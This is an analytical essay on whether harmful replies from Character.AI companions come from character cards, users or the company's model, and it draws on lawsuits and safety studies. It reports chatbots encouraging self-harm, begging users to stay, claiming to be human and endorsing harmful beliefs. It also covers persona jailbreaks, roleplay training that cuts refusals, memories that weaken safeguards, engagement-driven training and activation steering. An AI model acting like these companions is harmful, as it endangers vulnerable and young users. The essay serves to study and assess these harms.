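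The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January against Character.AI and its two founders, argues that manipulative replies originate with the company rather than the user because the company controls the model's design, training and safety filters. The state has not proved its case in court. Its argument requires only that the model, the memory features and the handling of romance make some replies more likely, whoever wrote the character, and not that anyone at the company wanted a particular reply.

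### A model that should feel human

Co-founder Noam Shazeer allegedly coded much of the model himself. In *Universally accessible intelligence*, an interview published by a16z, one of the company's investors, he said it was very important that the product "kind of feels human" and could talk about anything. He said making things up was not a problem, and asked what standard people hold a comic book to. That is reasonable for a pirate or a talking cat, since stories are meant to be invented. But Shazeer also expected people to bring their troubles to the characters. The Kentucky Attorney General quotes him saying in January 2023 that the service would be extremely helpful to people who were lonely or depressed.

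Neither remark shows that he wanted possessive or cruel characters, and a model that feels human could just as well be kind. The company's training methods give critics a more specific argument. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a company post about its in-house models. The company trained them first on example replies and then with reinforcement learning from user feedback, which makes the kinds of reply that users favour more likely. The post appeared more than a year and a half after Setzer's death, so the model he talked to may have been trained differently.

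Feedback of this kind can produce behaviour that nobody chose. Suppose a user says he has had a terrible day, and the model could either beg him to stay and talk or suggest he ring a friend. If users tend to rate the begging reply higher, training will make it more common. The same happens if the company rewards longer conversations and the begging reply keeps people talking.

Chai Research, the maker of a rival companion app, described a working system of this type in 2023. It trained a second model to score replies, used the scores to improve its chatbot, and reported that user retention rose by more than 30%. This is good evidence that feedback training can bring people back to an app, but weak evidence of manipulation, because people also come back to a character that is funny or writes well, and Chai's results don't show what Character.AI rewarded.

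Character.AI did try to bring people back in other ways. Blake and colleagues report that new characters emailed users to draw them further into the site's library. They also cite a company figure of 75 minutes a day for the average user.

Kentucky goes further and alleges in its complaint that the company used people's chats, including children's, to tune the model without their consent, a practice it calls "participatory finetuning". In October 2026 a group of states asked for limits on such training as a condition of any sale of the bankrupt company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky presents the practice mainly as a deception about data, but it also complicates the question of who wrote the replies. A student told the Carolina News & Reporter that the characters had turned out as they had because fans and ordinary people kept feeding the AI. If Kentucky's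 allegation is true, she is partly right, because users' chats helped to shape how the model replies. But only the company could decide which chats to train on, and anyone opening a new chat would get a model shaped by that decision as well as by thousands of strangers.

A change to the model can alter a character even if its author hasn't edited it. Blake and colleagues recall that when Replika, another companion service, updated its model, users said their companions had been given a "lobotomy". A Character.AI spokesperson told 404 Media that the company was always testing tweaks, and that some users might have been using a test version that behaved a bit differently.

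The forum post *Alignment fine tuning is character writing* gives a plausible explanation of where a character gets what its card doesn't describe. It reports that about 300 words of description produced only crude stereotypes, yet some Character.AI characters roleplayed well with cards of similar length and a weaker model. It concludes that the model must already know those characters, mainly from fan fiction. This is a guess based on experience rather than an experiment. If it is correct, a card with a famous name also brings in whatever fan writers have done with that name, and much fan fiction is romance.

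### What a character could remember before February 2024

Critics often say that memory turns a series of chats into a relationship. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, says Character.AI's companions can sustain a "relationship" across multiple conversations. But Character.AI has had several memory features, and it added some of them years after the events critics want to explain.

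The oldest memory feature is the context window, the length limit on each prompt, which has existed since the site opened. The paid subscription began in May 2023, and Kentucky lists "expanded memory" among its benefits. According to Wang, subscribers also had pinned memories, which the user selects, and auto-memories before May 2025. That month everyone received chat memories. These consist of a 400-character text box, according to RoboRhythms' *Character AI Adds Chat Memories*, and the text remains when the user leaves and comes back. In spring 2026 the company added Story Memory, for background and rules, and Facts, which Blockchain News says automatically records a character's quirks, relationships and history.

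| Feature | Who chooses what it keeps | Earliest known date | Available to Setzer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The company's software, by length | September 2022 | Yes |
| "Expanded memory" for subscribers | The company | May 2023, if part of the first subscription | Probably |
| Pinned messages | The chatting user | In sample code from July 2024 | Unknown |
| Automatic memories | The company's software | Before May 2025 | Unknown |
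| Chat memories | The chatting user | May 2025 | No |
| Story Memory | The chatting user | Spring 2026 | No |
| Facts | The company's software, with edits by the user | Spring 2026 | No |

Setzer began paying for the subscription in late 2023, so his characters may have had a longer memory. But Kentucky's description of the benefits dates from 2026 and could refer to a later version of the subscription. There is no evidence that Setzer ever had stored facts or automatic memories, so blaming his death on them is unsupported.

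A character can seem faithful without much memory. When a user reopens an old chat, the latest messages are still in the prompt, and the model continues in the same tone. A user persona also gives the model the same name and family ties every time. The user can supply the rest by remembering earlier conversations and referring to them.

The later features raise a different worry because they let users choose what stays in memory. A user who is enjoying a romance will probably pin the vows and the anniversary, but few people would pin the message in which they admitted to wanting to die. That message could then drop out of the prompt while the romance stays in.

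### What stored facts do to a model's caution

Memories can weaken a model's safeguards even when all of them are harmless. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' replies to harmful questions with and without access to the conversation histories of ten invented people, who talked about their hobbies, work and plans. The study combined five language models with five memory systems, each of which retrieved three memories per question. An automatic judge counted a reply as harmful if it went along with the question and gave usable details.

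Harmful replies became more common in all 25 combinations. The smallest increase in the average rate was from 23.1% to 26.8%, and the largest was from 9% to 30.9%. The rate also rose for questions about self-harm, from 5% to between 11% and 17% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, depending on the memory system, and from 1% to between 20% and 40% with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model.

Guo and colleagues think that innocent details about a user's life lead the model to assume the user has a good reason for asking a dangerous question. In one of their examples, a user had talked about hiking, and the chatbot took a harmful request for a question about campfires. To test this explanation, they added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as depression, loneliness or money trouble. With GPT-4o, the rate of harmful replies rose mainly for questions related to the theme. The subject of the memories mattered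 more than their number. Harmful replies also became more frequent when the researchers reworded the questions to fit the user's circumstances.

The experiment's results should worry a company whose users spend months telling characters how unhappy they are. But the chatbots tested were personal assistants answering one-sentence requests, with no roleplay. Setzer's messages to Daenerys were mostly about love and reunion, and a judge that checks for usable instructions would have missed much of what was wrong with the replies. The results are a better guide to the risks of the 2025 and 2026 memory features than to his case.

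They also suggest that a company can offer memory without taking on all of this risk. The memory system that stored more abstract notes caused the smallest increase in four of the five models. Guo and colleagues then added a step that checked whether a memory was making a bad request look acceptable. This check reduced the harmful replies and kept most of the benefit of memory.

### How distress becomes part of the plot

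Suppose an adult playing a knight writes that he cannot go on. If the prompt follows the layout of the company's published sample, his message appears under the knight's name after pages of courtly dialogue, with nothing to show that he means it about himself. The most likely reply continues the story, with the lady weeping, saying she could not live without him and making him swear to return.

The reply is competent fiction. But if the man meant what he wrote, it turns his despair into the best scene in the romance and gives him a duty to the lady when he needs a reason to talk to somebody. He will probably answer in role because she addressed him in role, and his answer makes another such scene more likely.

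A card doesn't need an instruction to keep a character in role, because the sample prompt ends with the character's name, which makes the next line the character's by default. This can lead a character to claim to be human. The Kentucky Attorney General cites a company help page titled with a user's question about a character that "started speaking as if it were a real person behind the keyboard". The user also asked whether people were watching the chats. Presumably the company wrote the page because enough people had asked. They seem to have been surprised, so they probably hadn't requested the behaviour, although a card's author could have described the character as human.

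Declarations of love are harder to attribute to the platform, because many cards on the site describe characters who would be expected to make them, such as a devoted boyfriend. Kentucky also describes the case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide in November 2023 and whose parents sued in September 2025. The character she was closest to, Hero from the video game *Omori*, allegedly told her how much it loved her. Her parents say that two other characters had sexual conversations with her. In October 2023 she told Hero that she was planning to write a suicide note. According to Kentucky, *60 Minutes* later reported that she had mentioned her intention 55 times and that the app had never alerted her parents.

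Setzer also had sexual chats with more than one character. Kentucky's lawsuit reproduces an exchange with Rhaenyra Targaryen, another princess from the same franchise. If one boy has similar conversations with two characters, the cause could be the boy. But Peralta was a different user who talked to different characters, and both children used the same service and whatever model it was running in late 2023. This is about the best argument in the lawsuits for blaming the platform. Its weakness is that both cases became public because the children died. With millions of teenagers on the site, lawyers could find two similar tragedies even if such conversations were rare.

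Card authors ask for jealousy more clearly than any other trait. Lee and Joseph found it written into the greetings of a whole group of boyfriend and husband characters. The Daenerys character's plea for Setzer to be faithful may be jealousy that its card didn't ask for, but nobody can tell while the card is private. It is also unclear whether a card asked for the behaviour of the suicide-themed character that discouraged Harrison Dupré and her colleagues from contacting a hotline.

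Some users say that the characters also started sexual roleplay. The Carolina News & Reporter spoke to users who encountered it without intending to, including a woman whose roleplay suddenly turned sexual. People may leave out their own part when they describe these chats to a reporter. But Character.AI wanted to reduce what teenagers "encounter", so it seems to have believed that this happened.

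The company's rules address only part of the problem. Its spokesperson told 404 Media that it did not support pornographic content and never would. A filter can look for explicit words, but it has much more trouble with a character that says it will be lost if the user leaves, because that sentence contains no explicit words and is harmless in most romances. By the day Garcia sued, the company had added a notice that appears when a user types certain phrases about suicide or self-harm and points to a crisis line. According to Kentucky, researchers working with *60 Minutes* later clicked past such a message and continued the conversation.

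### The chats in Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky blacked out its examples of harmful chats when it sued in January 2026, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October. The chats dated from 2025, according to the Reuters report *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026). One character allegedly insulted a user who was unhappy about their appearance and recommended dangerous dieting. Another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but it did not give every user's age.

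Horwitz cautions that it is unclear how these chats came about. Teenagers in trouble may have had them in private, or someone may have been testing the site. Adults could still edit a character's replies in 2025. The card also matters, because some people create bullies on purpose, and those characters insult the user by design. Kentucky's complaint also describes a character that promoted anorexia, which a reporter had found in 2024 using an account registered to a 16-year-old. Whoever made that card clearly shares the blame for what the character said. The company's warning appeared only after the harmful advice, and the conversation then continued.

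In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports trying and failing to reproduce the behaviour. This is mildly reassuring about the site in late 2026, after the company had restricted minors and added crisis tools, but it is little evidence about the site in 2025. Even on an unchanged system, a short test can easily miss a rare reply. If one reply in a hundred were harmful, a tester who drew fifty would have about a 60% chance of seeing none (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

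The complaint does include chats that an ordinary user reported at the time. In March 2025, three months after the company introduced its teen model, the user reported to its help centre that a character had become aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and told them to kill themselves. The help centre sent an automated reply saying it would look into the report. The exchange doesn't establish the user's age or which model wrote the character's messages, so the teen model may not have failed. Some part of the company's system still did, unless the user made up the report or had asked for a character like that.

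### What the company knew

The help-centre email, one of the few internal records to become public, shows that the company had received a specific warning by spring 2025. Kentucky cites another complaint, made by a minor that June. Neither shows what the company knew while Setzer was alive.

By 13 March 2025 the company's records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts, of which over 2.1 million, or about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. Bot Mutiny takes these figures from a notice that the states filed in the bankruptcy case, and the notice cites Kentucky. The true share of minors was probably higher, because until late 2025 the site accepted whatever birth date a user typed.

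For the earlier period, Kentucky relies mostly on the founders' careers and interviews. In February 2022 they co-authored a Google paper on LaMDA that set safety objectives for such models. Kentucky alleges that they launched Character.AI that September before completing the work needed to meet even the minimum. In April 2023 Shazeer said that large companies worried about releasing products "that can say anything" and that a startup could move faster. So he knew the technology carried a general risk and chose to accept more of it than Google would.

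That falls short of knowing that a child might fall in love with a character and believe that dying would reunite them. The most specific warning came from Meena, the founders' earlier chatbot, which former Google employees said had trouble with hints about suicide. If the founders remembered that problem when they opened a roleplay site to 13-year-olds, it would be stronger evidence than anything Shazeer said in an interview.

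Forty attorneys general joined the October 2026 notice, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They say the company marketed its service as harmless while knowing it posed serious risks. They had been investigating for some time and had tried to negotiate terms with the company, so they may have seen more than they have published. Horwitz's account of the unredacted complaint mentions chats and a user's report but no internal memo or safety test, so the public can't yet check much of the claim about what the company knew.

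### What users want from these characters

Defenders of the site can fairly answer that users ask for the features critics object to. The company sold better memory as one of the benefits of its subscription, and a character that forgets the plot or the user's name is a poor storyteller. Users also want characters to stay in role, since a villain who keeps stopping to check on the player's feelings would ruin most adventures for the adults who write them, who have done nothing wrong.

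Many users also say that the characters help them. Blake and colleagues sorted the characters young people discussed into seven types, including the Soother, the Trickster and the Dark Soul, and argue that each needs its own design approach. That seems right. A comforting character might break off the story at the first sign of real distress, while a villain could wait for a clearer sign. Common Sense Media, a critic of the site, accepts that it may help with loneliness and refers to at least two studies of companion apps, though it calls the evidence shaky. The Discord evidence also has a gap, since people whom the service has hurt are less likely to stay on its official forum.

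The company is still the source of the behaviour when the platform helps people. If the model's warmth comforts a lonely person, the company deserves credit, and Shazeer claimed that credit in advance when he promised to help the lonely and depressed. It is hard to see why a warm reply should count as the company's work when it helps someone but as the user's when it harms them. How much risk is worth accepting for the benefits, and for whom, is a separate question.

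The objection that critics find hardest to answer is that a dozen terrible transcripts don't show how often the service goes wrong. Character.AI was handling billions of prompts a day by 2024. At two billion replies a day, one harmful reply in a million would come to 2,000 a day, far more than Kentucky or the families have published. The company could then truthfully call such replies extremely rare even though thousands of people were receiving them. It had the logs needed to work out the real rate, but researchers without access to them have had to run their own tests.

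## What happens when the character, the model or the user is changed

A swap test changes one part of the system and holds the rest fixed, to test whether that part causes the harm. To test the character card, a researcher keeps the model and the user the same and replaces, say, a friendly character with a bully. To test the model, the researcher gives the same card to several models. To test the company's claim that users steer the chat, the researcher has different kinds of user talk to the same character. If the people who write the cards cause the harm, an ordinary card should produce safe replies with any model. If the model causes it, the same card should produce different behavior when the model changes.

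Cards and models could both matter, in which case each side would find evidence for its own prediction. Replies also vary at random, so a single transcript from each version proves little. Telling a 1% rate of harmful replies from a 5% rate takes about 280 replies from each version. Researchers usually have one AI system play the user to collect these replies and another judge them.

### Ordinary characters and users at risk

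*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested whether harm can occur without a harmful character card. The study used nine simulated users: a man and a woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder), and one man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of partners. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these users' messages, and a second program checked each message and sent it back for rewriting if it was out of character.

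Every simulated user first spent about 40 messages getting to know the character, then went through risky scenarios. Five scenarios were the same for every user, such as sharing bank details or confessing feelings for the chatbot while in a relationship. Four more were specific to each condition, such as a depressed user wanting to withdraw from friends, for a total of 25.

Juneja and Lomidze ran their main test on Replika, then repeated it on Character.AI, where they collected 1,586 exchanges of one message and one reply. They picked two widely used characters that they considered neutral, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and avoided openly toxic ones such as "Toxic Girlfriend" and "Alice the Bully", which could have inflated the results.

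OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled both sides of each exchange. It sorted the user's messages into constructive, neutral and four risky kinds: admitting to something unsafe, intending to do something unsafe, expressing a harmful belief, and attacking or threatening somebody. It sorted the replies into supportive, neutral, redirecting and boundary-setting. It also marked a reply as harmful if, in the context of the user's message, the reply encouraged or normalised risky behaviour, reinforced a harmful belief or otherwise undermined the user's safety. For example, "I'm here for you, whatever you decide" might be harmless when the user has described a bad day at work, but harmful when the user plans to get through the night by drinking.

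GPT-5 marked 35.7% of the Character.AI replies as harmful, or about 566 of them. The harmful replies were mostly supportive ones. Of the supportive replies to users who announced a risky intention, 60.3% were harmful, compared with 56.1% of those to hostile messages and 34.6% of those to harmful beliefs. Disapproval, disappointment and fear each appeared in fewer than 1% of replies.

This is good evidence against the idea that only harmful cards produce harmful replies. It doesn't rule out that the cards contributed, since a card called "Boyfriend" presumably leads the model to be affectionate, and never disagreeing is one way to do that. GPT-5 was also instructed to count failing to question a harmful belief as harmful, a stricter standard than many people would apply to a character in a romance. Juneja and Lomidze tested only two characters, both romantic partners, so their results provide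 little evidence about other kinds of character, such as a pirate or a study partner.

The simulated users were vulnerable by design and the scenarios led them towards danger, so the 35.7% is not the rate an average user would see either. The figure is also rather imprecise, because GPT-5 agreed with human labels for 86.8% of 250 replies, all from Replika. Most importantly for the question of blame, no second model played the same two cards.

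The study's closest equivalent to a model swap is its comparison with Replika, where 15.2% of replies were harmful with the same users and scenarios. The rate therefore didn't depend only on what users brought to the chat. But changing the service changes the model, character, memory and filter all at once, and Replika was not safer in every respect. On Replika, 71.8% of supportive replies to risky intentions were harmful, a higher share than on Character.AI. For supportive replies to harmful beliefs, the share was 13.8%, much lower than on Character.AI.

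One result from Replika resembles the pattern Barron found in Setzer's logs, where open talk of suicide got a better response than hints did. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies in the scenario with the most direct suicidal thoughts, but in the scenario about withdrawing from friends, 46.9% were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Each scenario produced only about 32 replies, so the percentages could change considerably if the study were repeated.

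Automatic judges may have the same blind spot as the chatbots. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), Ren and Ebrahimi had 20 models judge 2,123 real Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit. Some detected explicit harm well but had limited success spotting harm that was only implied.

### One model, three characters

A test by Singapore's media regulator came closer to changing only the character card. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used Character.AI's default model throughout and tested three characters, "Best Friend", "Bully Cheerleader" and "Therapist". The same six simulated users, aged 13 to 68, talked to each one. The user was thinking about suicide in half the conversations and planning it in the other half.

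Each character had 120 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5.4 checked the conversations for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, playing down the problem or taking the place of professional care. A single reply could show several kinds. The researchers called a conversation high-intensity if it contained at least five instances of these behaviours.

| Character | High-intensity conversations | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Shaming the user | Endorsing a harmful belief |
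|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Friend | 85.0% | 15.9 | 0.02 | 3.1 |
| Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% | 17.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Therapist | 92.5% | 15.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

*The last three columns are averages per conversation across both kinds of crisis.*

The bully was hardly more likely than the friend to have a high-intensity conversation. Even the therapist's lead over the friend could be due to chance, with 120 conversations each. The choice of character had a much clearer effect on the kind of harm. The bully shamed users about three times per conversation and the friend almost never did, but the friend endorsed harmful beliefs more often. Swapping the bully for the friend would therefore have reduced the insults but not made the character safe.

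This is strong evidence against the prediction that ordinary cards are safe, but the percentages can't show much difference between cards, because conversations averaged 15 or more harmful behaviours and nearly all passed the threshold of five. The characters' most common harmful behaviour with users planning suicide was taking the place of professional care, and only four of the six experts who reviewed the definitions agreed with how it was defined. The researchers then revised their definitions. The experts did not check the labels GPT-5.4 gave the conversations.

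Liao, Lim and colleagues also tested four general chatbots without character cards. The share of high-intensity conversations was 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.5% for Grok 4.3. Grok's result shows that a chatbot can do very badly on this test without a character card. The gap between Claude and Character.AI can't be attributed to the model alone, because Claude also had no card, and the researchers say their data cannot determine whether system prompts, training, product design or other controls caused the failures.

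Character cards made more difference in a broader survey, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026). The researchers put 5,000 questions designed to draw out unsafe answers to characters on 16 services, including Character.AI. On each service, they divided the full set among 100 popular characters and again among 100 randomly chosen ones. The services gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general models. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of the 16 services, but its rate was still higher than every general model's.

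Within the same service, characters described as cruel, vain or corrupt gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than the service's average, and humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones about 10 points less often. So people who write cruel characters do seem to get more unsafe answers. But a humble character on an average service would still give unsafe answers about 55% of the time, far more often than the general models. On Character.AI, popular characters were also significantly less safe than random ones.

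Wei and colleagues compared existing cards without rewriting any, so something about the cruel characters other than their cruelty could explain part of the spread. They also asked every question in a new chat, and many questions were about fraud, crime or security threats. A character that explains a crime to a new user is a different problem from one that becomes possessive over several months.

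### One card, ten models

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team with a similarly named lead author, provides the clearest test of changing the model. It compares ten models on the same 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character suited to that user and a scenario designed to elicit one particular kind of harm from the character. The model playing the character received only the character card and the conversation, and was not told that this was a test. The model playing the user was instructed to press for the harmful behaviour.

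Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the character went along with it. On average, 3.80% of conversations became unsafe with GPT-5.6 Luna and 43.18% with Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. These are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with Juneja and Lomidze's shares of replies. Still, the rates differed elevenfold with the same cards, as critics of the platform would predict.

The simulated user responded to whatever the character wrote, so longer conversations diverged. The fairest comparison therefore uses conversations with only one reply, where the model hadn't yet influenced what the user wrote. In those conversations, the rate already ranged from 1.24% to 23.18%.

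Averaged over the ten models, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.80% with one reply to 28.14% with seven. In 84% of the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe, the first reply was still safe, so a company testing only first replies would miss most of the failures. The increase doesn't prove that models get worse as a chat goes on, since a conversation with seven replies has more chances to go wrong.

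The five models with the lowest failure rates had more trouble with relationships than with other subjects, averaging 9.54% across disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, compared with 6.37% for the remaining categories. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest overall, failed 27% of the time on infidelity. So a model that reliably refuses to discuss crime might still play a controlling partner.

None of the ten models was Character.AI's, and GPT-4o wrote the cards, so *CompanionSafe* doesn't show where Character.AI would have ranked. Its seven-reply chats are also much shorter than the average Character.AI chat.

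Models differ partly in how readily they play bad people. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested leading models on characters from across the moral range and found that they played kind characters well but villains much less faithfully. They did worst at deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which conflict with their safety training. If a card asks for a manipulative husband, one of these models may produce a mild one, while a less cautious model will follow the card more closely. A company whose customers want convincing villains has a reason to prefer the less cautious model.

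Training a model for roleplay can also unintentionally make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, each to play a different character. The original model refused 98.46% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the copies refused 74.78% on average. The drop was larger for more villainous characters.

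The effect also depended on the starting model. In a smaller test with ten characters and three sets of harmful requests, roleplay training reduced Llama's average refusal rate by 22 points, from 95.06% to 72.97%. The rate fell by 13 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and by only 7 for Google's Gemma 2.

Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this loss by identifying the training examples that pulled a model towards unsafe behaviour and keeping the model close to its original answers on those examples while it learned the role. Llama trained this way refused 87.08% of the requests and played its characters about as well as it did after ordinary roleplay training.

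In the same study, adding unsafe guidelines to Llama's prompt, without retraining it, lowered its refusal rate on one set of requests from 91.40% to 63.30%. Ordinary roleplay training without those guidelines had a similar effect, lowering the rate to 69.31%. This gives the company's position some support, because a card author who writes explicitly dangerous instructions can make even a cautious model less safe. But few cards contain such instructions, whereas a roleplay model's training affects everyone who uses it.

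Character.AI has not published refusal rates before and after its own roleplay training. The tests by Zhao and colleagues used direct requests for harmful help, which are much easier to recognise than a lonely user's hints.

### The same change in the user, with opposite results

In the Singapore test's conversations about planned suicide, changing the user made more difference than changing the card. The conversations contained an average of 29.2 harmful behaviours when the user was a 68-year-old widow and 8.9 when the user was a 26-year-old woman. These averages combine the three Character.AI characters with Replika. The company could fairly cite this difference when it says that what happens in a chat depends on the person chatting.

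Systems respond differently to a change in the user, though. Liao, Lim and colleagues compared users who were thinking about suicide with the same users once they had begun planning it. With GPT-5.5, the share of high-intensity conversations fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, as one would hope when the danger becomes more obvious. With Grok 4.3, it rose from 65% to 100%. Harmful behaviours by Character.AI's "Best Friend" rose from 10.6 to 21.2 per conversation.

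The simulated users changed in the same way each time, but some systems became more careful and others less careful. Some of the change may come from GPT-5.4 rating explicit conversations more harshly, but that can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 improved. The difference in offers of help was even larger. When users were planning suicide, the general chatbots suggested crisis services or assessed the danger in 96.7% of conversations, compared with 17.9% for the companion apps.

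So even if a user's despair did steer the chat, the system determined where it went.

### How to divide the blame between a card and a model

Suppose a company measures harmful replies with two cards and two models. The figures here are invented to show the arithmetic:

| | Safe model | Risky model |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe card** | 1% | 10% |
| **Risky card** | 5% | 40% |

Going from the safe pair to the risky pair raises the rate by 39 percentage points. If the company changes the card first, the rate rises from 1% to 5%, and changing the model then takes it to 40%, so the card seems to account for 4 points and the model for 35. If the company changes the model first, the rate rises from 1% to 10%, and changing the card then takes it to 40%, so the model accounts for 9 points and the card for 30.

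Neither order is the right one. A common solution is to average them, a method that game theorists call the Shapley value:

card = (4 + 30) ÷ 2 = 17 points

model = (35 + 9) ÷ 2 = 22 points

The shares add up to the full 39-point rise, but they are less exact than they look. The risky card alone adds 4 points, and the risky model alone adds 9. The other 26 points, two-thirds of the rise, appear only when the risky card and the risky model are combined, which statisticians call an interaction. The averaging assigns half of those 26 points to the card and half to the model, but the measurements don't require an equal split.

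The company could truthfully say that a safe card would have reduced the rate from 40% to 10%, and its critics that a safe model would have reduced it to 5%. Those reductions of 30 and 35 points add up to far more than the original rise because either change would have prevented most of the same harmful replies. In a case like this, there is no single answer to whether the card or the model was responsible.

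The size of the interaction also depends on whether the rates are compared as multiples or in percentage points. The risky card multiplies the rate by five and the risky model by ten, so someone thinking in multiples would expect 50% from the pair and find 40% unsurprising. Percentage points are more useful for working out how many people received a harmful reply.

No published study has tested all four combinations of two cards and two models on Character.AI. The Singapore team changed the card but kept the site's default model, and the *CompanionSafe* team changed the model but used none of Character.AI's. In these tests, changing the model usually changed the rate more than changing the card, but the comparison is uneven because the *CompanionSafe* team tried ten models and the Singapore team tried three cards. Adding a second user would double the combinations to eight and raise the number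 of orders in which the changes could be made from two to six.

### Replaying the Daenerys chats

In the most useful experiment for the Setzer case, Character.AI would rebuild the prompt exactly as it stood before an important reply, such as the request that he stay faithful or the final "please do". This would require the Daenerys card, his user personas, and the full logs with every edited and regenerated reply marked. The company would then have several models continue that prompt a thousand times each. These should include the model he was using, the teen model introduced that December, a later default model and one from another company.

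If 30% of the original model's replies included a request for faithfulness, compared with 1% of the other models' replies, the model would be the main reason for that request. If the request was about equally common with every model, the card and the conversation would have made it likely whichever model was used. The company could also remove any jealous traits from the card, or reduce it to the name Daenerys, and generate the replies again. It could also restore any messages about suicide that the length limit had removed. If "please do" then became rare, the limit would have contributed to the last reply.

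The result of replaying the final reply with other models would still need careful interpretation, because each model would receive months of romantic conversation that the original helped create. A cautious model might continue that romance even though it would never have let it develop. Replays from earlier points would help, but a person or a program would have to write Setzer's messages from there on, and neither could reliably reproduce what he would have written.

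Nobody outside the company has the materials to run this experiment. An adult with an account could do a small model swap by sending one public character the same messages under each of the site's chat styles. Neither of the studies that simulated long conversations on Character.AI reports trying this. It could answer the question about Setzer only if one of those styles used the model he talked to. Whoever ends up with the company's files may still be able to run the full experiment if the old model and the logs survive the bankruptcy.

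## Persona capture and where a disposition resides

Even if the Daenerys chats were replayed perfectly and only the old model kept producing requests for faithfulness, Character.AI could say that the old model was simply better at playing Daenerys, and that the jealousy was part of the character. This assumes that a tendency which appears only when a model plays a character belongs to the character, not to the model.

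Persona capture happens when a model's replies start to follow the character it plays instead of the limits of its default persona, the character it shows when nobody asks for another. The phrase doesn't seem to be an established term, and researchers use different names for the same effects depending on the cause. They call it a persona-based jailbreak when a user writes a prompt designed to make the model play someone lawless, and emergent misalignment when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, call it persona drift when the default persona gives way during a conversation.

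Persona drift also has an older and nearly opposite meaning. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work on models that gradually lose an assigned persona because they attend less to their instructions as the chat grows. A chatbot playing Daenerys would drift in this older sense if it forgot that she has dragons. It would drift in the newer sense if it ignored every limit a helpful assistant would respect, even though it may be playing Daenerys perfectly.

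### A player of many characters

All of these terms assume that one model can play many characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave an early academic account of this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), drawing on a 2022 forum post by a writer called Janus. They argue that the conversation adds to or overrides a character's opening description, so a user can lead the model, "deliberately or unwittingly", into a part its designers never intended.

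The parts a chatbot can play come from the novels, screenplays and biographies in its training text. Shanahan and colleagues point out that love triangles are common in stories, so a suitably prompted chatbot will play the rejected lover.

"Role play with large language models" compares the model to someone playing twenty questions who never picks an object. The player gives answers that fit the earlier ones and, if the human gives up and asks what the object was, names something that fits them all. Regenerating that last reply may produce a different object. Character.AI's regenerate button can change a character's personality in the same way. With the same character card and chat, the princess may be jealous in one reply and forgiving in the next version of it. A character is therefore a spread of possible characters that narrows as the story goes on.

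Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the model has no true voice behind its roles and that it is "role-play all the way down". The company might welcome this conclusion, since it implies that the model has no self that could be cruel. But they also warn that someone tricked into sending real money to a real bank account would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. Their analysis covers base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further as assistants. They were unsure how well it would apply after that further training.

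Three Anthropic researchers took up that question in February 2026. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the later training selects and refines one character, called the Assistant, from the many a base model can play. If they are right, the default persona is itself a character, and persona capture means that another character has taken over from it.

On one view, each training example works as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. A child praised for bullying may become a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in the school play may become a good actor. Similarly, a roleplay company that trains a model on a possessive lover's lines might teach it to play possessive lovers when a script calls for one, or might make it possessive in general, depending on how clearly the examples mark the lines as a performance.

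Marks and colleagues are unsure whether characters explain everything a model does. On one extreme view, the model has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the other, it has no aims and runs its characters much as an operating system runs programs. On a view in between, a simple mechanism chooses among the characters. Their example is a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to search for whichever character holds a particular user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that aim. Nobody has shown that Character.AI's model worked like this, but training on user feedback could push a model that way.

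### Finding a character inside a model

Researchers can look for characters in a model's internal activity as well as in its replies. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. A direction is another list of the same length. To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect replies that show it and replies that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

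v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method for persona vectors, the directions that Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A plain description of the trait is enough for software to set up the comparison. Researchers can then change the model's behaviour while it writes by adding some multiple of the direction to its activations h:

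new h = h + αv

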